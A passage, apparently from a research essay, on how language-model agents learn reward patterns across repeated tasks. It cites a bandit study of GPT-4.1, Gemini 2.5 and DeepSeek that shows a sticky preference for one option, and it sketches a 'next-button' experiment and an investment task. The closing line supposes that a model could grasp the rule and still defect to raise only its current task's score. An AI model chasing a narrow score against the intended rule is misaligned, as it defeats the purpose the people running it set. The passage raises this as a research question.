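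*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives language-model agents a simulated set of rooms and devices with hidden rules about sequences and counts, but each attempt is again independent of the others.

Some older models might never press enough different buttons to find a pattern. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose repeatedly between two options, X and Y, each rewarded a quarter of the time. The models almost always began with X, and an early reward often kept them there. At its strictest setting, Gemini 2.5 chose X 61% of the time on average, but the rate varied so much between runs that in many of them it must have stuck largely to one option. Sticking to one option loses nothing when both are rewarded equally often, but in the next-button task it would forfeit every reward.

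The next-button task would be easy to run on a current model, with each press as a separate task in a session. Between tasks, the harness could keep the full conversation, only the agent's notes, or nothing. A strong model with the full conversation would probably find the pattern quickly, since it could see which button earned a reward after each previous press. The investment task would be more informative, because a model could understand the rule and still defect if it considered only the current task's score.
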